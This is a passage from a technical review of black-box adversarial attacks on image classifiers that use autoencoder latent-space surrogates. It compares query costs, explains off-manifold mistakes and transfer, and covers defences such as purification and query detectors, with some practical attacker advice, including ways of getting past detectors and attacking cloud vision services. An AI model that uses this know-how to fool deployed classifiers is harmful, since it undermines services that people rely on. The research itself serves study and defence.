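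According to Khine and colleagues, the GAN-based attack needs fewer than 20,000 queries per image, compared with hundreds of thousands for an earlier unrestricted attack. They also criticize its dependence on a generator trained for one kind of image. A generator of faces cannot produce a convincing street scene, so an attacker would need another generator to target a traffic sign classifier. Even with faces, GAN inversion is imperfect, and the final image lacks details that the generator cannot reproduce. An autoencoder trained on varied photographs is easier to reuse, although it also loses detail.

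### Access and cost compared

Where possible, the table gives one representative untargeted result for each method. The attacks without queries allow a maximum change of 0.1, while AutoZOOM, TREMBA and DifAttack++ allow about half that. Without an attack, the seven classifiers in the first two rows average 87.1% accuracy. Figures are directly comparable only if they have the same targets and budget, as the last column shows.

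| Access | Attack | What the attacker trains | Queries per image | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Li and colleagues' prototype scheme | An autoencoder on up to 20 labelled images | 0 | Accuracy of seven classifiers falls to 29.3% | Adversarial pixel restoration |
| None | Adversarial pixel restoration, jigsaw | An autoencoder on up to 20 unlabelled images | 0 | Accuracy of the same seven falls to 24.8% | Prototype scheme |
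| Scores | AutoZOOM | An autoencoder on unlabelled images | 1,743 | 99.7% success on VGG-19 | TREMBA |
| Scores | TREMBA | An encoder and decoder that fool known classifiers | 8 | 100% success on VGG-19 | AutoZOOM |
| Scores | DifAttack++, transfer start | Two autoencoders, using adversarial examples from known classifiers | 11 | 100% success on VGG-16 | None directly |
| Scores | Bayesian optimization | A Gaussian process for each image | Under 200 | Similar to or better than earlier attacks with the same limit | None |
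| Labels | Latent-HSJA | A generator for one kind of image | Under 20,000 | Success depends on resemblance to the source | None |
| Scores or labels | Latent-space surrogate | A classifier on codes, using the target's answers | None after training | No published result found | None |

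## Where latent-space surrogates fail

A latent-space surrogate responds only to what its encoder keeps, and an attack that submits decoded images can make only the changes its decoder can produce. These two limits cause failures that pixel surrogates avoid. An attack can also fail because the latent codes are fragile or because the target has defences. Most of the evidence comes from white-box attacks on pixel classifiers and from tests of autoencoders alone, so it shows where the design is weak but not how often these attacks would fail.

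### Mistakes off the image manifold

Training on natural images does little to determine how a classifier responds to changes that move an input off the image manifold. If most of the target's mistakes lie off the manifold, an attack confined to decoded images will miss them.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) describes this problem in a small network whose training data all lie in a linear subspace. Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of training examples, so any part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The network therefore responds arbitrarily to perturbations in those directions, and they can change the predicted label. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect.

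Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer a similar account of deep networks in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. The decision boundary moves close to the image manifold early in training, then bends into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples suffice because the network develops steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, which also means a tiny step off the manifold can cross the boundary.

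To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders. They measured how far PGD had to move an image to change its label, first without restrictions and then with every step projected either onto the directions the decoder could produce (on-manifold) or onto those it could not. The table gives the distances as multiples of the unrestricted distance. The last column shows what the on-manifold figure would be if the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction. This is √(n/k), where n is the number of values in an image and k is the number in its latent code.

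| Dataset | n | k | On-manifold attack | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold, random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.64 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.23 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.70 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

The on-manifold attacks needed roughly four to six times the distance, while attacks that avoided the manifold needed almost no extra distance. But a random gradient would give penalties of a similar size, so the results fit a simpler explanation in which off-manifold directions are far more numerous but not individually more dangerous. Under either explanation, an attacker limited to changes the decoder can produce needs a longer step.

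The autoencoders also reconstructed images poorly. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attack moved images by only about 0.30 and 0.15. Shamir and colleagues also report mean squared errors that imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but even these are larger than the perturbations. The directions they call on-manifold may therefore not be accurate at the original image.

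Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by generating their own images. A program drew curves from a set of parameters, and a ResNet-34 classified each curve by whether it crossed itself. They could attack the parameters directly and then recompute the true label. After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75% accurate. The most effective attack on the parameters reduced accuracy to 94.8%, while a barely visible attack on the pixels reduced it to 12.86%. The remaining mistakes on the manifold tended to involve curves that people would also find ambiguous.

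Few real classifiers are trained on 66 million perfectly labelled images. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, including letters generated from 1,000 fonts. Ordinary adversarial examples left the data manifold at nearly a right angle. Adversarial examples on the manifold also existed but were harder to find, and they became rarer as more training data reduced the test error. More data barely changed how often ordinary attacks succeeded. An attack through a decoder should therefore work better against a poorly trained target than against an accurate one.

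Pixel attacks can search many more dimensions than latent-space attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 classifier was over 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs of a class. This measure can overstate the dimension of a curved surface, but a second estimate that allows for curvature still gave at least 500 for the generated images and about 20 for photographs. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would encode an image of this size as 64 numbers, so its decoder could produce only a small part of such a region.

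The opposing evidence comes from attacks that use equal numbers of on-manifold and off-manifold directions. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) sorted the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 images by how much the training images vary along them. Under the same Euclidean limit, attacks restricted to the 500 directions with the most variation reduced a classifier's accuracy to 12%, while attacks restricted to the 500 with the least reduced it to 22%. By contrast, Shamir and colleagues' off-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 images had 23 times as many directions available as their on-manifold attack. The directions with the most variation only roughly approximate a curved manifold, but *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes an attack that stays on an exactly known one, the surface of a sphere. Stutz and colleagues cite that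 paper as evidence that classifiers also make mistakes on the manifold.

### Do off-manifold mistakes transfer?

All these attacks were white-box. A surrogate attack works only if the surrogate and target make the same mistakes, and they may be less likely to share off-manifold ones. In the two-layer example, off-manifold mistakes come from the random initial weights, which differ between networks.

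Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that ordinary attacks transfer poorly because they drift off the manifold and exploit quirks of the surrogate. Their attack keeps the perturbation in pixels and within its budget, but passes the altered image through a filter P before the surrogate S classifies it:

maximize L( S(P(x + δ)), y )

The filter can be a simple operation such as resizing, a denoising network or a latent diffusion model. Changes that the filter removes no longer affect the loss, so optimizing the loss does not favor them. The attack also learns a starting perturbation that works on slightly varied copies of the surrogate. Liu and colleagues report better transfer for ten existing attacks in 28 configurations, tested on 12 convolutional networks and transformers.

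If the filter is an autoencoder, S(D(E(x))) can be written as g(E(x)), where g is the decoder followed by the pixel classifier. The method therefore supports the idea of attacking a classifier that takes only latent codes as input, although this g learns nothing from the target. The gains are weaker evidence for the manifold explanation, because resizing an image does not project it onto a manifold and the learned starting point may account for some of the improvement.

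*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests the link between transfer and the manifold more directly, but on unusual examples. These are images changed so much that people may no longer recognize them, while the classifier keeps its original label. When the changes were small, examples closer to the manifold were more likely to transfer from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-11. An example that transferred ranked closer than one that did not 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As the changes grew, this relationship disappeared and then reversed.

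Staying near the manifold may therefore help most when the perturbation budget is small. It is not necessary for transfer, because the pixel attacks Shaar and colleagues tested transferred very well between convolutional networks. Shamir and colleagues leave open why attacks transfer.

### An encoder that does not suit the target

An encoder trained on other kinds of images may discard features the target model uses, which limits how closely the surrogate can match the target even before the attacker sends any queries. For example, training an autoencoder only on faces does not teach it to preserve the texture of tissue under a microscope.

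Resolution can cause the same problem. The speed-limit digits in the earlier example occupied 20 by 20 pixels of a 512-by-512 photograph. The first Stable Diffusion encoder produces four numbers for each 8-by-8 block of pixels, so about 25 numbers cover the digits. If the attacker shrinks the photograph to 256 by 256 before encoding it, only about six numbers cover them. If the attacker instead works at a higher resolution than the target, the perturbation may rely on fine detail that disappears when the target shrinks the image.

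No one has measured how a mismatched encoder affects a latent-space surrogate's fidelity, but related attacks give some indication. Malik and colleagues' attack was weaker when its autoencoder was trained on paintings instead of photographs. But Khine and colleagues' ImageNet autoencoder worked about as well for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 that classifies Places365 scenes as on one that classifies ImageNet photographs. Scenes resemble ImageNet photographs more than paintings do, and Khine and colleagues' attack restored the detail lost in reconstruction. It also had no classifier g that missing information could harm.

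An autoencoder can be inadequate even when it is trained on the target dataset. Stutz and colleagues trained theirs on the same face dataset they used in their attack, but most of the resulting on-manifold adversarial examples were unrealistic.

An attacker can reduce the risk without more queries by encoding the same query images with several encoders, training a g for each, and comparing their fidelity on held-out answers. The best score will slightly overestimate fidelity because it was selected from several, so the attacker should keep some answers aside for a final check. The attacker can also train an encoder further on unlabelled images like those the target classifies.

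### Fragile codes

An encoder that keeps the right information can still produce codes that are hard to attack reliably. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, tested how easily small changes to a code damage the decoded image. Starting from a code z₀, they used PGD to search for

z* = argmax ‖ D(z) − D(z₀) ‖², with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r

where r limits the change to the code. They attacked three kinds of variational autoencoder, with codes of ten numbers for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CelebA. Image quality fell on all three datasets as r increased, and the decoded pictures became significantly different from the originals.

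Lu and Chen suggest two causes. Training images may leave gaps in the latent space where the decoder has learned nothing useful, and the standard normal distribution that a variational autoencoder imposes on its codes may not match the real distribution of images. Deterministic autoencoders, which output a code directly instead of a mean and a spread, performed better.

If the attacker submits decoded images, a fragile decoder can turn a small change in the code into one that exceeds the pixel budget or ruins the image. The classifier g may also be unreliable in gaps between training codes, as Kos and colleagues found when codes labelled as fours did not decode to fours. A fragile encoder causes the failure described earlier, in which a pixel change fools g but not the target.

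These experiments used small networks and measured damage to pictures, not attacks on a classifier. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder gives so little weight to the bell curve that it may behave more like a deterministic one, but Lu and Chen did not test it. They found that adversarial training made variational autoencoders more robust to changes in the code. Malik and colleagues' restoration training makes the encoder's output less sensitive to small pixel changes.

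### A guarantee and its assumptions

Surrogate attacks usually have no guarantee of success. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) offer one in *Contract And Conquer* for an attacker who retrains the surrogate after every failure, but their surrogate takes pixels as input rather than latent codes.

To attack an image x, the attacker queries the target on x and 299 similar images, trains a surrogate on the outputs, and uses it to find an adversarial example that differs from x by at most δ. If the target gives this example the same wrong label as the surrogate, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, the attacker adds the example and the target's output to the training set, retrains the surrogate, and searches a smaller region around the failed example. Each step between successive examples is at most t times as long as the previous one, where t is less than 1.

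The proof assumes that the surrogate gives every collected image the same label as the target, with its top score more than 2m ahead of the next. It also assumes that every search finds an image that the surrogate mislabels, and that no score changes by more than γ per unit of maximum pixel change. The attack then succeeds by the time the number of rounds n satisfies

(n − 1) · ln(1/t) ≥ ln( δγ / m )

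By then, the step between successive examples is too short for any of the surrogate's scores to change by m, so the surrogate gives the latest example the same wrong label as the previous one. Because the previous example is in the training set, the surrogate's label for it matches the target's. The target therefore mislabelled the previous example too, and the attack had already succeeded.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every search succeeds. Some targets have no adversarial example within δ of a given image. In that case, a surrogate that matches the target on all the collected images will eventually have no adversarial example in the shrinking region either, and the search will fail. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check the assumptions in practice, and they list relaxing this one as future work.

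The guarantee can also take many rounds to apply. The experiments used t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. If m were 0.1 and γ were 10, the attack would need about 250 rounds, but the attacker had only 200 of 500 queries left after building the training set. The attack still succeeded on all 100 test images against an ImageNet ResNet-50 that returned only labels. But the average maximum change was 0.153, more than δ, so some of the adversarial examples must have been outside the region the proof covers.

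Replacing the pixel surrogate with g(E(x)) can break the first assumption. In the earlier four-value example, the encoder keeps only the first two values, and the target's score is x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. The images (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, −1.5, 0.5) have scores of 1 and −1, so the target labels them differently, but the encoder maps both to (1, 1). If the attacker has collected both images, no g can match the target on both, so the guarantee no longer applies.

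Codes that are merely close together cause a milder problem. If two images with different labels have codes a distance d apart, at least one of g's scores must change by more than 2m over that distance. The closer the codes, the steeper g has to be, which tends to increase γ. With t = 0.99, every tenfold increase in γ adds about 229 rounds to the bound. The attack is likely to run into this problem because it collects images that differ only slightly from one another.

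Two images will rarely have exactly the same code when codes are long. The attacker can check how well g fits the collected answers and, if g cannot match them all, switch to another encoder or a surrogate trained on pixels. The guarantee also concerns a single image, so the encoder needs to preserve the relevant detail only near that image and in the other images the attacker collects.

### Adversarial training and purification

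Adversarial training changes the target model so that fewer small perturbations fool it. It protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Xiao and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on pixel attacks, on attacks through a generative model's latent space, or on both. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under white-box PGD.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
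|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| With pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| With latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| With both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Ordinary adversarial training left the classifier weak against latent attacks, while training on both kinds of attack kept most of the protection against each. The two attack columns are not directly comparable, because the latent attack limited changes to the latent code and could alter the pixels much more than the pixel attack could. The comparison also has no baseline for images decoded without an attack, so reconstruction may have caused some of the errors. A latent-space surrogate attack would be weaker than either, since the attacker would not have the target's gradients.

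In the simplest form of purification, the defender passes every image through an autoencoder before it reaches the target, so the defended target is T(D(E(x))). This removes whatever the autoencoder discards, including many perturbations from pixel attacks. But an image produced by the attacker's decoder may pass through almost unchanged.

Purification can help an attacker who has the same autoencoder. The defended target depends only on the code E(x), so using that encoder no longer limits how closely a latent-space surrogate can match the target. In the four-value example, g(z) = z₁ + 0.5z₂ matches the defended target exactly. An attack designed for the undefended target might still fail. Adding a decoded difference moved (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.6, −0.5, 0.5), which brought the undefended target's score to zero, but the purified version, (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0), scores 0.5 and keeps its label.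 An attacker who can query the defended target can train g on its outputs and continue the search until the label changes. A defender can avoid giving the attacker this advantage by using a private autoencoder.

Kindermans and Staats note that defences based on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. Diffusion-based purification is a stronger defence than a plain autoencoder, but Latent Transfer Attack, which uses large perturbations, still got past DiffPure more than half the time.

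### Detecting attacks

Some detectors, such as *GeoDetect* (2026), examine each image separately. GeoDetect is designed for vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent an image's content as a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of clean images vary mainly in certain directions. In an experiment with a convolutional version of CLIP, adversarial images shifted more of the embedding into directions where clean embeddings vary little, and a detector can measure this shift. Attacks through a decoder might be harder to detect this way if they produce more natural embeddings, but the decoder can also introduce its own artifacts.

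Other detectors compare queries from the same user. Attacks that search for an adversarial example send many nearly identical images, so the service can store a compact fingerprint of each recent query and flag close matches. This defence is less suited to detecting an attacker who trains a surrogate on unrelated natural images, because those queries can look like ordinary use. Papernot and colleagues' augmentation would be easier to detect, because six doublings turn each seed into a group of 64 related images. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker may need only one query per adversarial example, which leaves no series of similar queries to detect.

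A service can also look for users whose queries have an unusual distribution, or limit the number of queries per user. Both defences target the surrogate's training stage, but they can affect legitimate customers who send large batches or unusual images. None of these defences has a published test against a latent-space surrogate. Attackers can adapt to query detectors too. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost zero to almost 100% against several detectors that compare each query with earlier ones.

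### Testing the design fairly

A comparison between a latent-space surrogate and another attack can easily favour one side. Every method in a test should have the same feedback, interactive querying and other data, the three factors Suya and Hong use to classify attackers. Chistyakova and Pautov gave their attack up to 10,000 held-out images to choose from, which HopSkipJump does not need. Both attacks had about 500 queries, but the results do not show how much of the difference between them came from the extra images.

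Query counts should include the queries used to train and check the surrogate. An attacker who uses 5,000 queries on a surrogate and then one on each image needs 5,001 queries to attack a single image, but an average of six per image to attack 1,000. The results should therefore show how the average number of queries per image changes with the number of images attacked.

The most useful baseline is a pixel-space surrogate trained on the same set of the target model's outputs, with the same unlabelled images available for pretraining. A fair test also needs a surrogate trained without querying the target, and the same limit on pixel changes for every attack, measured after decoding and clipping. If the attack submits decoded images, the test also needs the success rate for images that were only encoded and decoded.

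Comparisons also need properly tuned baselines, as Suya and Hong showed by strengthening a weak one. Chistyakova and Pautov list a perturbation limit of 32/255, or about 0.125, for their baseline Square Attack, a query-based method, but report an average maximum change of 0.250. They may therefore have run it with different settings from those they describe.

Tests on commercial services add uncertainty because researchers cannot see how the service prepares images or when its model changes. They should record the date, query the unaltered images again at the end and decide in advance which label changes count as mistakes. Small samples also add uncertainty. In Huang and Zhang's ten-image test on Google Cloud Vision, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from about 55% to nearly 100% for TREMBA and from 35% to 93% for NES, so the test cannot show which method succeeds more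 often.

Results from local models may not carry over to commercial cloud services. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of transfer attacks on major cloud platforms, Mao, Fu and colleagues found that no surrogate architecture was consistently best and that simpler surrogates did not necessarily work better. A test of latent-space surrogates should therefore include several encoders, several versions of g and more than one service.
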